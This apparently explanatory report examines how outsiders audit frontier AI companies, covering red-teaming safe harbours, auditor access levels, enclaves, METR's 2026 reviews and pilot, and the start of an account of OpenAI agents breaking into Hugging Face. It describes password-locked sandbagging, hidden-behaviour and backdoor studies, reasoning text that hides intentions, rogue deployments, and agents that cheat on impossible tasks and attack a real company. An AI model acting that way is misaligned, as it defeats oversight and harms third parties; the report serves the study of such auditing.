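Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 transparency questions by saying that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. It also said that describing its training data could help someone poison that data by planting material that makes a model misbehave. It objected that the industry had no standard way to report environmental impact.

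The worry about competitors is reasonable. IBM and Writer published their computing figures, but they were not competing to build the most powerful models and had less to lose. The security argument is weaker as a general defence, since Google and Anthropic described their protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the point. Google could also fairly object that the scoring gives the water used in training the same weight as a test for dangerous capabilities.

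None of these objections applies to an outsider who tests a product already on sale. Companies have restricted this testing mainly through their terms of service.

### Bans, lawsuits and the proposed safe harbour

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help. The company's rules usually forbid such requests, and its monitoring software may not distinguish a researcher from a criminal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and reported that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest.

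The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved, but one case was public. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had shown that Midjourney would produce close copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without explanation. New accounts cost money, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. In its terms of service, it warned users that if they deliberately infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

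A company might also sue. American law allows civil claims against people who use a computer system without authorisation or get around the technical locks on copyrighted work. It is unclear how these laws apply to someone who tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, and a university researcher may not want to become the test case.

Longpre and colleagues argue that researchers respond to these risks by choosing safer topics or sharing their findings only with friends. Much of the testing was on Meta's Llama 2, because researchers could download it and run it on their own computers, where no company could suspend them. The evidence on deterrence comes from informal conversations among people who had done such research anyway. That sample leaves out anyone who gave up, so it may understate the problem, but the people in it would also benefit from the paper's proposal.

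They propose that companies make two promises, which together they call a safe harbour.

1. The legal promise is not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat such research as authorised and waive any conflicting terms of service.
2. The technical promise is to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, and to restore those it suspends by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or independent reviewers could hear appeals.

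In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would therefore get a confidential report first, as in *Gender Shades*, but it could not keep the findings secret permanently. It also could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

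One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. The proposal works well against this in lawsuits, because a court would look at what the person had done, and research that broke the rules would lose its protection. Account suspensions are harder, because a company that waits to see how somebody uses dangerous instructions has already provided them. Advance approval therefore seems necessary for the riskiest tests. That brings back some of the gatekeeping the proposal is meant to remove, although a university would be a less self-interested gatekeeper than the company.

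More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI had already extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety before the paper was published, after reading an early draft. This is one of the clearest examples of an AI company changing a policy because of outside criticism.

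The main development since then is a voluntary standard, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) announced on 20 January 2026. HackerOne runs schemes that pay people to find security flaws. Companies that adopt the standard agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also promise to support researchers who are sued by someone else.

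CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* named no frontier developer that had signed up to the framework at launch. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control through their own programmes. OpenAI selects its outside testers and decides what to commission from them. Anthropic's policy on security flaws supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree on the timing first. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a researcher who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm may not have found a security flaw.

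### Companies that let nobody in

The best argument for public audits is that they can include companies that would never admit an inspector. The Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI without their help. If evaluators followed the Red Cross in commenting only on places that had let them in, the most secretive companies would get the least criticism, and Anthropic might get more than xAI just because it had given evaluators access.

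These audits are also becoming cheaper. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, the Stanford team had an AI agent search public sources alongside its human researchers. For each company, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 of the 100 questions and missed information the researchers had found on eight. People still had to check its work because some of what it found was irrelevant.

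Outsiders can study some uncooperative companies' models more closely than that. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights of major models, so researchers can download and test them without an account that the company could suspend. With a closed model, researchers can only send questions and read the answers, which may not reveal a hidden objective. They cannot test a model at all while the company uses it only internally.

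## How much of a model an auditor must see

Sending questions to a closed model and reading the answers is the weakest form of access to the model itself. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least this much, because the answers show how the model behaves in practice and the method works on any kind of model. How much more an auditor needs depends on what the audit is trying to find out. Researchers have only recently begun to measure what deeper access adds, and it sometimes adds less than expected.

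### From queries to company records

Auditors can measure how often a product makes a particular mistake by querying it, and the *Gender Shades* auditors needed no other access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why black-box access, which shows the auditor only the model's inputs and outputs, fails for rarer problems. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they mostly find the failures they think to look for. They will probably miss a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave, unless they happen to type it. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

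At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had worked almost entirely by querying them. Casper and colleagues pointed out that researchers had devised several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the internals of an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. This supports the claim that internals help people find flaws, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes find flaws without the internals of the model they are attacking.

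A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still be capable of doing so. To find out, an auditor needs a version without the training that makes it refuse, the ability to turn off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and the model's unedited reasoning text. The auditor can then test what a criminal could get from the model if its safeguards failed. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring companies to give outside evaluators at least this much access, though they admit that the code is open to interpretation. The code also suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with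 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even without safeguards, a model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor who can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) may be able to bring out the hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to find those two. It spent 160 hours on queries and on probes, small programs that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones as sandbaggers. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly.

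That is still a poor score, but after fine-tuning on a single correct answer, both sandbaggers performed at full strength. Some of the harmless models improved too, which is why the team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the harmless models. For an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, its full strength matters more than whether it was sandbagging. The evidence is thin, though, because both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that learned to sandbag in some other way.

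The value of reading activations is less certain. In principle, activations can help an auditor show that a model doesn't do something, which is hard to show with queries. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If nothing in the activations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, the chatbot can hardly be adjusting its answers to suit them. That would be stronger evidence than a long list of even-handed replies.

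In practice, the current tools often disappoint. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58%, and none of them read the model's internals. They used a second model to write varied prompts that, for example, made the target continue raw text or write the user's next message. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and not with others, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%. Even the three best tools needed more access than a customer has, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let a customer make the model write the user's next message.

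An auditor may also need training data and internal documents. In the contest described earlier, only the team with the weights and the training data found the model's hidden objective, and the data may have helped as much as the weights. Training data can show where a behaviour came from, and whether test questions leaked into training and inflated the model's scores. Internal documents can show whether a developer ran a test ten times and published only the best result. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR would have needed the internal reports to check this.

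These records complement access to the weights but can't replace it, because a backdoor may not appear in any document. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Anthropic later offered METR deep access.

### What more queries can replace

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for poor access with more queries or more computing power. For each audit task, they trained a small neural network, again called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it received and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. Combinations that produce equally good audits form a level curve. If one curve joins deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade depth of access against number of queries.

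One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries. For reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of seeing inside makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

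The results were very different for detecting a dishonest developer, who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. The probe must detect the substitution. Its score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no answer, it scored about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw number behind the answer raised the score by 0.08. The layer (a stage of the model's computation) nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

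The last task was to recognise lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters that had been instructed to answer falsely. It used the same metric.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given only the text scored slightly lower than one with access to a single layer, even with thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the average score, and with 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Results differed greatly between models. With the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and only on Mistral could more transcripts replace internal access.

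An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore decide what to measure before negotiating access. For a fairness audit, it should spend the money on queries and analysis rather than on negotiating with the company's lawyers over internals. If it suspects the company of faking answers, more queries won't help until it can see at least the raw numbers. To detect lies, it could ask to see only one layer near the output, which the company would probably accept more readily.

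The lie detection result may not hold in real audits, however. The probe's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. For one kind, it did no better than guessing on two of the models. Training on more transcripts of the original kind usually made the probe slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds. Real auditors rarely have labelled examples of the lies they are worried about, so 0.67 is probably closer to the score they would get. They might gain more from collecting several kinds of lies than thousands of one kind.

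"Computing power" here also means only the size of a probe, which has at most 200,000 parameters. An auditor who wants to run or fine-tune a large model still needs expensive hardware. The experiments did not vary access to weights or training data either, so they do not show how much fine-tuning helps an auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that confidence in an audit also depends on how long it lasts, how much of the company it covers and how much the auditor relies on the company's word. They propose four AI Assurance Levels and loosely estimate the costs.

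| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, reasoning text, filters switched off, a few documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some internals, test logs, part of the training data, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
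| 3: high | Several years | All internals, training data, relevant internal messages, constant monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, an auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules. At level 3, an auditor could vouch that the company had not carried out any large training run in secret. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat.

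The levels cover the whole company because a developer has many models and keeps changing them. An auditor may examine the public product and miss a riskier version that only employees use. The company may also relax a filter soon after the auditor leaves.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets. They thought level 3 would be very difficult at best and level 4 was infeasible for now.

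This proposal is based on reasoning and includes no measurement of how much more a level 2 audit catches than a level 1 audit. Results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that confidence will not rise by the same amount at each level of access, since an auditor measuring fairness gains little from seeing a model's internals. The higher levels make most sense when the company may be hiding something, which no test of a single model can rule out.

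### Inspecting a model without taking its secrets

The simplest way to protect a model is to leave it where it is and bring the auditor to it. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", where selected people examine confidential records but stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. METR has worked on company premises at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

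Guards and monitored laptops can stop a visitor from copying the weights, but they do little to ease the companies' fear of leaks to rivals. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the bigger risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. The auditor's test questions are less safe. If the tests run on the company's computers, the company may see the questions and could train its next model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

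With a remote interface, the auditor doesn't have to travel to the company. In one design, the auditor writes a test on a mock version of the model and sends it to the company, which runs it on the real model and returns the approved results. OpenAI has long offered a simpler version, an interface through which customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 without receiving its weights. Interfaces can still leak information about a model, because the probabilities it assigns to each word may reveal its size and parts of its design. They also tend to protect the company but not the auditor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, object that the company has to read and approve all the auditor's code. The auditor also can't tell from the results alone whether the company ran the test on the right model.

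A secure enclave is supposed to solve both problems. It is a protected area of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test would run as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on the software.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the version it approved, and the chip maker's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.
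3. The company sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the test took under two hours once the model and data were in place. But it used only GPT-2, which anyone could already download, and five rows of a biology dataset from the institute.

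In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test in which both sides had real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested it with questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

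AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Rewriting the model's software to use only public components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the subject of the audit. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or OpenMined.

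The test also gave AVERI only the model's answers, so its advantage over ordinary queries was hiding the questions. The test ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that auditors might learn too little about such a system from one chip's output, and that someone left alone with a chip might tamper with it.

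Cryptographic proofs could show whether the company sells the same model the auditor tested. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company publishes a fingerprint of the weights and then proves that a particular answer came from those weights, without revealing the weights themselves. The customer or auditor must also check that the fingerprint belongs to the announced model, because otherwise the company could supply a valid proof about a different model. *NanoZK* (2026) includes this check in its procedure.

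Producing these proofs is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs are much larger and contain some of the model's weights and activations. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for one answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 in which the time to check a proof stays constant, though the company would still have to produce the proof.

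Proofs about how a company trained a model are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimated how long they would take for models of up to 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations on synthetic data and adding up the times. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using enclaves instead and putting the signed test results in a public register, so that customers can check whether they are using the audited model. Neither method can show that a model is safe, or that the company has no other model.

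An enclave also cannot interview an engineer or judge whether meeting minutes leave something out. A person has to learn the company's secrets to assess that kind of evidence, so the company has to rely on contracts, supervision and its control over what the auditor publishes to protect them.

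## METR's 2026 pilot with four AI companies

METR's early work with AI companies let the companies control what the public learned. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were informal trials under nondisclosure agreements, and METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. By May 2026, it had persuaded four competing companies to give it access to their internal models for a joint public report that none of them could veto. METR made several concessions in return and published a list of them.

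### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It planned to publish the report with some passages removed, so it gave METR both the full and redacted versions and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

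METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much of it.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether any missing passage mattered to a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

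Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how successive models differ and how far its internal research had got. METR found these redactions fairly small and justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Readers of the final version learned that Anthropic had shared an estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4. They could also see where each gap was and knew that somebody outside the company had read the missing text.

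Anthropic also found a mistake after questions from METR, which had asked it to confirm a list of assumptions. Some concerned the reasoning text that the models write before they answer. Developers check this text for signs of bad intentions, and training that penalises such signs may teach a model to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the text. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and suggested steps to avoid such pressure in later models, as METR had recommended.

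This is good evidence that access is valuable, because an outsider with only the public report would not have known there was an answer to question. It also shows that a company's first answer may be unreliable, even if the mistake was honest. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list or directly verify its estimates of computing power, and it interviewed only one employee to check the answers. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under their nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes.

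METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same criteria to five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR thought one of these contained no intellectual property, though it agreed the passage was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR also thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. These are small complaints, but a company that expects such complaints to be published has a reason to label its redactions honestly.

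The four criteria covered only passages that Anthropic had removed from its report. METR had also asked the company more than two dozen questions, but it did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the answers. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not. METR did rephrase one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR said it wanted to limit such company reviews to redactions in future.

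METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one on the draft it received in February and one on the revised draft Anthropic wrote after METR's comments. In the later version, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Readers can compare the two versions to see what Anthropic fixed, which they normally can't do with a confidential inspection.

METR could have made one of its remaining criticisms without special access. Anthropic's report stated that none of 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Its public documentation for the model showed that five of them had originally thought this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

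### How the pilot worked

In both reviews METR was responding to an argument that Anthropic had written. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set a larger goal, an assessment of the risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry. The pilot began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped it negotiate the agreements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process, which had five main steps:

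1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning text.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. Much of this came through a detailed questionnaire that METR had designed. It brought out facts missing from public documents, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.
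3. METR wrote a private report for each company, much as the CPT first sends its findings to the government concerned.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a notice, without asking for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR assessed the companies rather than particular products, and it did not time the assessment to a product launch. A developer's staff may use a model well before customers can, so a review at launch may come too late to address risks inside the company. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

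A "rogue deployment" is a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. The pilot's main finding, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down.

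| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| METR's task | Review the company's risk report | Review the company's risk report | Write its own assessment |
| Company's power over METR's text | Review before publication | Redaction and a general veto | Approval of non-public facts, but no veto |
| Notice of redactions | Anthropic marked each one | Anthropic marked each one | METR noted only those it thought highly relevant |

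### What METR conceded

A company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved some of its non-public information for the report. Approval came after METR had written the private reports, so a company could apparently read an unfavourable one and then leave. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public would still have received a report on four companies, and the industry would have looked safer than it was. Nothing indicates that this happened, and the four that stayed include most of the obvious candidates. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar bias in one-off reviews that developers can choose whether to undergo, since a company may be more willing to commission one when it expects a good result.

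Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a company's absence from the report. METR may not have invited xAI or Microsoft, for example, or they may have declined, or joined and left. METR's website lists Amazon, alongside the four participants, as a past partner in piloting risk assessments, but doesn't specify which pilots Amazon joined. This doesn't establish that Amazon dropped out of this one, but readers can't rule it out, which is unfair to Amazon and to any company that METR never asked. METR may not be free to clarify, because it treats its relationships with AI companies as potentially confidential.

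United Nations inspectors announced that they were giving up on their visits to Rwanda and Australia, but with a silent exit, the public does not learn that an inspection has failed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unexplained refusal against the company, which nobody outside can do without knowing about the refusal.

Companies that stayed in the pilot could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes in the text only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It admits that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

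Readers who trust METR's judgement can assume the missing details would not have changed its conclusions, but they cannot tell how many details are missing or which claims had more support than the public report shows. In this respect the pilot was less transparent than the two earlier reviews. The comparison is a little harsh, because Anthropic's redactions were gaps in a finished document, while much of the pilot's evidence was questionnaire answers and test results that METR was unlikely to publish in full. METR could still have published the number of redactions for each company.

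Anonymity also causes a problem when a report attributes a bad practice to one unnamed company out of four. The other three share the suspicion, and the responsible company escapes most of the pressure.

In some cases, METR also left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It lists this as one effect of needing good relationships with the companies, though a careful editor would cut many such claims anyway. METR does not say in its summary whether it cut weak favourable claims as readily. The absence of criticism of a company on some point therefore does not show that METR had none.

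METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Readers can still learn a lot about the industry from the report, but it gives customers and legislators little help in deciding which company to pressure. The Future of Life Institute's grades are cruder, but they show which company scored lowest.

A ranking might have been misleading, though, because METR did not have the same evidence about each company. One METR researcher had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately, and METR used the results in the joint report. Ranking the companies could have penalised Anthropic for allowing a closer look.

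All of these concessions tend to make the companies look better. A problem that appears in the report deserves to be taken seriously, because it remained despite the companies' redactions and METR's own caution. The omission of a problem is much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Who needs the relationship more

METR depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges that this influenced the design of the pilot and many smaller decisions. It still stands by its conclusions, and regards the pilot as a step towards a kind of assessment that others could repeat. It also wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

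METR went a little further in its launch announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, and said that the companies "had no editorial control". That is true in that they could not change METR's conclusions, but a company that can withhold facts or withdraw altogether has some influence over what the assessor writes.

The strongest argument for the pilot is the access it secured. Four rivals let the same outsider test their best internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR says the breadth and depth of this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. If Google or Meta would have refused to join without a silent exit, the public probably gained from the deal. But METR describes the exit as an option it offered, so it is hard to know whether the companies would have accepted less favorable terms.

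A reader who commented on METR's summary put the main criticism well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR needs a company's permission to assess its internal models, but the company can keep developing and selling AI without METR.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay is about Anthropic's later plan to host METR evaluators, but most of its objections also apply to the pilot. Gyges's main objection is that METR is not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no money from the companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a valuable gift. Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small. The last objection, which Gyges ranks as perhaps the least important,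 is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

That last objection is more serious than Gyges suggests. An evaluator has to use a company's models to test them, so some free access is unavoidable, although METR also uses that access for general research and engineering. More staff would help with the workload, but neither money nor staff would give METR a right to stay.

Conflict-of-interest rules would not solve this either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears that anything short of a glowing review will mean no further invitations. METR had this incentive too, since it hoped to run the pilot again within the year.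 That doesn't show that METR softened a conclusion, and an evaluator that only wanted to please the companies would probably not have published such an embarrassing list of concessions.

The companies want outside assessments. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes a May statement by Beth Barnes, METR's head, that METR was struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments were requesting. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions it cannot fully document in public. METR's assessments can help with that only if people believe METR is free to criticise the company, which gives METR some leverage. The leverage is much weaker with a company that cares less about its reputation for safety or can find a more lenient evaluator.

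A legal duty would make the relationship less one-sided. Charnock and colleagues point to Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on managing catastrophic risk. A company under that duty cannot go without an auditor, though it can still choose which one to hire. Without such a duty, METR must renegotiate its terms for each project, and in October 2026 it accepted another review of Anthropic's work that the company had the power to veto.

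## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

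Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Hugging Face could examine its own servers without anyone's permission, and on 29 July it published a post-mortem with lines of code and evidence from its systems. It counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over two and a half days. But its records showed only what the agents had done to Hugging Face, and OpenAI had the text of their reasoning about it.

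OpenAI let METR read that text. They agreed terms on 29 July, and three investigators started work at OpenAI that evening: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

### The terms

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the investigation's terms in detail. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though virtually all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The investigators could answer seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour.

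The question was fair, although a yes would shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test, which other people had written. METR largely answered yes. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits. The investigators spent the credits on analysing OpenAI's own records, so they were less of a gift than they sound. Still, METR could have afforded to pay for them, as it had just announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. Paying would have removed one reason to doubt its independence.

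OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Since nearly everything the investigators saw was non-public, OpenAI could in theory have removed most of their findings, though the public would at least have known the terms. That is better than letting companies withdraw silently, as METR had offered in its pilot earlier in the year.

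OpenAI's right to redact most visibly affected the excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 excerpts word for word. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from quotations. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name and some context on how it had trained and used the main model involved. The removal of that context matters most, because anyone trying to work out where the behaviour came from would start with the training.

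METR stated on the front page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of what was important, as they did in the pilot.

OpenAI also commented on four drafts, and METR made corrections and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR decided what to do with the comments and stands by its conclusions, so OpenAI did not have editorial control. But comments on emphasis and tone can change what readers take away. Unlike METR's March review of Anthropic, this report came out in only one version, so readers cannot see what changed.

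### Two days become six

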